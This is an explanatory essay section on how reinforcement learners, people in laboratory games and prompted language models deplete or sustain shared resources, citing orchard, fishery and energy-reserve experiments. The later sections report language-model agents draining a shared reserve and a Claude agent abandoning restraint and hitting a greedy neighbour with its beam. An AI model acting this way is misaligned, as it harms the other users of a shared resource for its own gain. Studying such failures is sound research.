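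One reply is that owners can make the change conditional on everyone else's consent. Willis and colleagues describe reward exchange as a contract in which agents commit to sharing a fixed proportion of their future rewards. They suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits in the same way. Fishing quotas often fail because each nation still has an incentive to overfish. On the open map of SocialJax, seven agents with individual rewards collected 67 apples in total, an average of fewer than ten each. With a common reward they collected 420, or 60 each if divided equally, so an owner choosing between those two outcomes has good reason to sign.

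An owner would do even better by staying out while the other six signed. *Get It in Writing* (2022) prevents this by letting any agent propose a contract and any single agent veto it, so an agent that refuses has no contract to exploit. The contracts move reward from one agent to another without changing the total, for example by making an agent that defects pay a fine to the other.

Such a fine changes the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that took more earned 4 while its restrained neighbour earned nothing. The next table adds a fine of 1.5, the amount used in one of the paper's examples.

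| Own choice | Other holds back | Other takes more |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1.5 |
| Take more | 2.5 | 1 |

Holding back is now the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents would also accept the contract, because it raises their expected payoff from 1 to 3. Neither has to become less selfish. According to *Get It in Writing*, learning agents that could make such contracts came close to the best possible outcome in several environments.

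A contract about actions must specify who gives reward to whom in every relevant situation, and in an orchard somebody would have to observe who ate the last apple in a patch. An agreement to exchange rewards needs only one number, the share that each agent keeps, and a record of what everyone harvested. But it reduces the harvester's reward even when the harvesting does no harm, and under the shares that worked in the orchard, each agent gave away more than two-thirds of its reward.

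Both depend on enforcement, since an agent that can hide part of its harvest or refuse to hand over what it owes faces the original dilemma again. Owners also won't all gain equally. An agent that can defend a rich territory, like the lone tagger of 2017, may earn more from a depleted orchard than from an equal share of a healthy one. Its owner would veto an equal exchange, so the others would have to offer a larger share.

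## The same kind of game played by people and by language models

Independent learners start with no knowledge of how a resource grows, and they learn which actions earn reward only by trial and error. People and language models can read the rules beforehand and think ahead. If they exhaust a shared resource too, the structure of the game is enough to cause depletion, even without learning from individual reward. If they sustain it, the difference must come from something independent learners lack, such as foresight or the ability to make an agreement.

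In this comparison, people, language models and trained agents have much the same incentive, but almost everything else differs. In most of the games below, each player earns money for its own harvest or is told to look after its own interests. The games can therefore show whether depletion also happens without a learning algorithm, but not whether all three deplete a resource for the same reason.

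### People collecting tokens

Perolat and colleagues modelled their orchard on laboratory games in which people steer a figure around a screen and collect tokens that grow back. The closest is the one Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) introduced in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*. Five people shared a grid of 29 by 29 cells for four minutes at a time. Players earned 2 cents for each token they collected, and tokens grew back faster where more remained.

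The grid started with 210 tokens. If everyone in a group harvested as fast as they could, the group would collect only a few more than that before the grid was empty. With the best strategy, a group could expect to collect about 665. That strategy is to keep half the cells filled for most of the period and clear the grid at the end. Since 210 tokens fill only a quarter of the grid, the group would first have to wait for more tokens to appear.

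The researchers had 33 groups, 165 people in all, play six periods each. For three periods in a row, group members could chat by text before each period, fine one another during it, or do both. In the other three periods they could do neither. A fine took two tokens from its target and one from the sender. The three periods without chat or fines came first in half the treatments and last in the other half.

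Groups that began in silence emptied the grid within about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first. The table shows the total harvest that the researchers' regression estimates imply for these groups.

| What the group could do | Tokens, first period | Tokens, third period |
|---|---|---|
| Neither chat nor fine | 289 | 269 |
| Fine only | 289 | 263 |
| Chat only | 407 | 442 |
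| Chat and fine | 411 | 420 |

Groups did much better when they could chat. They discussed when and where to harvest, and a common plan was to leave all the tokens alone for a set time. Groups that chatted in their first three periods did not earn significantly less after the chat was removed. Nothing enforced their agreements, and each person still earned money only for their own tokens. As with the common signal in the simulated fishery, the improvement suggests that the game was partly a coordination problem, unless the participants cared about more than their own tokens. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including a better understanding of the resource, changed expectations about the others, and peer pressure, but their experiment doesn't separate these.

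Fines without chat did not help. Groups used about three per period, which cost them only about nine tokens, so the main problem was that fines didn't change how people harvested. Fined participants slowed down if their group had been able to chat, but otherwise behaved no differently from anyone else. The researchers suggest that people fined without explanation can't tell whether the sender objects to how fast, where or how much they harvested. Some participants also said they held back from fining others for fear of retaliation.

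Fines may even have weakened agreements. Among groups that had both options, only those that used fines earned less in the later silent periods. But the groups chose whether to use fines, so those that did may already have been getting on badly.

The failure of silent fines also suggests that the 2017 beam did more than penalize players, because it reduced the harvest even if its target learned nothing. In earlier laboratory games without space or movement, fines raised the group's gross earnings, though their cost often outweighed the gain. Players may therefore find fines harder to interpret when making many small decisions in real time.

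People also emptied the grid much sooner than the simulated agents did. The 2017 agents needed about 900 episodes before they began to deplete the orchard, while silent groups of people did so in their first four minutes. This fits the explanation that agents must learn to harvest before they can overharvest, since people can steer towards a token from the start. The human groups played only six periods, so nobody knows whether they would have recovered after hundreds more, as the DQN agents did.

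### Territories by agreement

In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) let participants in a similar game talk face to face and observed the rules they made over three rounds. Participants could harvest anywhere in every round. Without communication, groups depleted the resource rapidly every time. When they could talk, they divided up the space and found various ways to slow the harvest.

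Participants who had already taken part in an experiment with private property made effective rules sooner, though they mostly copied the property system they knew. Newcomers needed one more round to reach the same level of resource use, but invented a wider range of rules.

Perolat and colleagues cite this experiment as a case in which territories emerged spontaneously. No experimenter imposed them, but the participants had agreed on them in conversation. The lone tagger in their 2017 study held its corner of the orchard by force, without any agreement from the agents it kept out.

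*Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008) reports the earlier private-property experiment, in which participants could pay to replace open access with private plots. Half of them did. Both group earnings and inequality rose under private property. On the 2017 maps with walls, returns also became less equal as it became easier to exclude others.

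### Communities that manage their own resources

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist and co-author of these laboratory studies, had already found that many communities avoid depletion without private owners or outside control. For *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared existing case studies of irrigation systems, forests, fisheries and livestock herding. According to Berge and van Laerhoven (2011), the comparison led to eight design principles associated with long-lasting resource systems. Successful communities monitored use, for example, and punished repeated violations more severely than first ones. Other communities failed. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues note that groups are more likely to succeed if they depend on the resource, can meet to discuss problems and can make their own rules. A comparison of case studies can't prove that a particular rule preserved a fishery, because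 communities that adopt good rules may differ in other ways too. But the surviving commons refute the claim that users who share a resource inevitably destroy it.

### A learned policy that manages people

A reinforcement learner can also manage a shared resource that people use. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, trained one to divide a pool of money among four players. The pool starts with 200 units. In each round, the learner gives every player a share, and each player decides how much of it to return. Returned money grows by 40%, but the pool never exceeds 200. The game ends when the pool runs out or after 40 rounds, a limit the players don't know about.

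Suppose the manager divides the whole pool equally among the four players, giving each 50 units. The players can refill it if each returns about 36 and keeps 14. If one of them keeps all 50 while the others return 36, the pool falls to 150, and everyone's next share drops to 37.5. The defector gains 36 units now and loses 12.5 from its next share. The three players who cooperated also lose 12.5 each, without the earlier gain.

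Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can play, so the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people's play in several hundred games. The manager was then trained on games with these imitations. Its reward was the total that all four players kept over the whole game. The researchers then tested the manager on 40 new groups of people and compared it with three fixed rules, each also tested on 40 groups.

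| How the manager divides the pool | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% |
| Half equally, half by what players returned | 30% | 30% |
| Only by what players returned | 60% | 0% |
| Learned policy | 65% | about 36% |

Under the learned policy, players earned about 150% more in total than under the best fixed rule, which divided the pool based only on what players returned. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. Under the fixed rule, a player who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and could never rejoin. The learned policy also often cut players off, but it usually let them back in soon. It also adjusted its generosity to the amount left in the pool. The researchers used what they learned from the learned policy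 to write a simpler rule that players liked better.

So a reinforcement learner rewarded for everyone's earnings can learn to sustain a common pool, even when each user could gain by taking more than their share. The manager's short exclusions resemble the 25 steps that a tagged agent spends out of the orchard, but the manager excluded players who contributed little, whereas the 2017 agents tagged rivals to get their apples. The manager also had sole control of every share, so it did not face the independent learners' problem that an apple one agent spares may go to another.

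### Language models and a shared energy reserve

Language models learn from large amounts of text before they play a game. In most experiments, researchers describe the situation to the model in words and ask for an action, and the model's parameters don't change during play.

GovSim (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, was an early test of whether groups of language models can preserve a renewable resource. Most groups failed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise later research. Outcomes depend on the norms that models develop, differences in power between them, and whether the game includes a mechanism to support cooperation. Stronger reasoning doesn't reliably help, and capable models can fail to cooperate even when they would lose nothing by cooperating.

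GovSim showed that groups often fail, but not how scarce a resource must be before depletion begins, or whether the same resource could have lasted. In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues examined both questions with the energy reserve described earlier. Four copies of the same model each control a household that produces and uses electricity. A household has 7.25 kWh to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, so even if it stores all of its surplus in its battery, it is 2.75 kWh short. It can switch off up to 3 kWh of its night-time demand or draw on the reserve, which all four share. If the reserve runs out, the household has to buy expensive power from the grid.

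The reserve holds 60 kWh and starts half full. Every day a stock S grows by

rS(1 − S/K)

where K is the capacity and r sets the speed of regrowth. Growth is fastest at half capacity, where it comes to 15r kWh a day. The four households are short of 11 kWh in total in every condition. The researchers changed only r in the main comparison, so that the maximum regrowth was above, equal to or below that amount.

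Each model had instructions to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The models could not communicate or see how much the others had drawn, and they were not told that a run would last 24 rounds.

The table shows how far below its fastest-regrowing level the reserve was, on average. A score of 0 means it never ended a round below that level, and a score of 1 would mean it was always empty. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

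| Maximum regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh (abundance) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 11.00 kWh (equal to the shortfall) | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 10.00 kWh (scarcity) | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh (greater scarcity) | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models maintained the reserve when regrowth could cover the shortfall and overdrew it when regrowth could not. The prompt was the same throughout, so the models had no general tendency to drain shared resources. At the greatest scarcity, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum regrowth, and the reserve was almost empty in 29 of 30 runs. Households bought between 93% and 99% of their grid power in the second half of the run, so the models that had drained the reserve also bore the later expense.

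They could have avoided this with a small cut in electricity use. When scarcity was greatest, the shortfall exceeded the maximum regrowth by 1.83 kWh per round. If each household had switched off about 0.46 kWh of its 3 kWh of flexible use, the reserve could have stayed near its starting level. This estimate ignores a slow loss of capacity from ordinary use, but the researchers also calculated that the reserve could last.

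They calculated two benchmarks, one in which a planner chooses a single policy for all four households to maximise their total service, and one in which each household looks after only itself. At a discount factor of 0.95, the households preserve the reserve in all four conditions under both benchmarks. At 0.90, self-interested households overdraw it by about as much as the language models did, with scores of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion in this game, because self-interested households that care enough about later rounds preserve the reserve.

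Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the models as behaving like impatient optimisers, but point out that this doesn't show how much a model actually values the future. The reserve would look the same if a model planned badly, misunderstood regrowth or failed to coordinate with the others. The description also fits one of their other tests poorly. When they made the reserve regrow quickly but increased demand to keep it equally scarce, the language models did much worse than even impatient households should have done, scoring between 0.630 and 0.717, compared with 0.193 for the benchmark at 0.90.

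The benchmarks are approximate as well. They include only policies that contribute, switch off and request fixed fractions, and assume the game never ends. The researchers checked the self-interested solution with a search that could have missed a better deviation.

At the greatest scarcity, a higher reasoning setting helped only Gemini, whose score fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's score rose to 0.463, a difference that could be due to chance, and Grok's barely changed. These results suggest that too little reasoning isn't the whole problem.

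### Frontier models in the orchard

In *OpenSocialJax* (October 2026), Guo and colleagues tested eight newer and stronger models on a version of the orchard itself, each in a team of five copies. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. The map has six patches, and the apples differ in colour and ripeness. Models have to discover which apples earn the most points and how an apple's colour and ripeness affect how soon another replaces it. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps on each of three maps.

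The models' instructions explained that an empty site regrows only if apples remain nearby, and that a patch eaten bare stays bare for the rest of the trial, so the models did not have to discover this danger. The one exception was a site whose apple rots on the tree, which recovers even with no apples nearby. The instructions also stated that only a player's own points counted for that player.

Even so, every team ate its last apple before the end of every trial. Most teams stripped the orchard early and did not learn to make it last longer. Claude Opus 5.5 kept apples growing much longer than the others, but its orchard lasted longest in the second trial and then ran out sooner as its agents gave up on restraint.

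Claude's agents averaged 13.5 points each, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol, the next best, and 8.3 to 9.3 for the rest. Restraint explains only part of that lead. Claude's agents ate about 16 apples each and the other models' agents about 14, estimated by dividing each model's points by its average points per apple. Claude's agents also ate 72% of their apples at the most valuable stage of ripeness, compared with 35% to 52% for the other models. Waiting for an apple to ripen raises an agent's own score if nobody else takes the apple first, so some of what looks like care for the orchard may have been skilful harvesting.

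The researchers then put one Claude agent in a team with four other models. Its advantage disappeared, and the orchard died as early as it did with teams of the weaker models. The agent still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to support regrowth. "Apples held back mostly go to others," it wrote in its notes. Users of the theoretical fishery overfish for the same reason. In another game, the agent noted that hitting the greediest neighbour with its beam once or twice had not stopped that neighbour.

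Guo and colleagues also drew a payoff diagram. They told some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score, then tried every mix of the two. The selfish copies earned more no matter how many of their neighbours cooperated, so the game had both fear and greed, as in Willis and colleagues' diagram for trained agents. However, they tested each mix on only three maps, and the three-sentence instructions for each role may be open to many interpretations.

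### What prompted models can reveal about trained ones

Both experiments show that agents can deplete a shared resource without first training on rewards from the game, but they are weaker evidence about why independent learners do so. Guo and colleagues told the models in the orchard to pursue their own score, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told the models sharing the energy reserve to secure their own supply, whereas a DQN or PPO agent gets no instructions and changes its policy only in response to rewards. Language models have also learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about overfishing and the tragedy of the commons, so any restraint they show may come from that text rather than from the game.

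The notes in *OpenSocialJax* narrow the gap somewhat, because they let an agent carry lessons from one trial to the next. But writing notes over five trials is very different from learning from reward over thousands of episodes, and in the energy experiment the models had no record of earlier rounds.

Neither experiment let the models talk to one another, although talking helped people most. For a direct comparison, researchers could give teams of language models the same chat that Janssen, Holahan and colleagues gave their participants and check whether the resource lasts longer, during the chat and after it ends.

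### Systems in real use

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that the same problem could arise wherever AI agents share a resource that they can deplete, such as computing capacity or emergency reserves, but their experiment doesn't show that it has. They describe the reserve as an abstraction, not a model of a physical battery system, and they did not test rules or limits that an operator might impose. All the depletion by trained agents and language models described so far took place in simulations, so it doesn't show how often deployed systems deplete shared resources.

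The performance records of individual agents would not be enough to detect such a case. In the first 12 rounds of the energy experiment, households got nearly all the power they needed while the reserve was shrinking. An operator who checked only whether each household had electricity would not have noticed the problem until the reserve was nearly gone.
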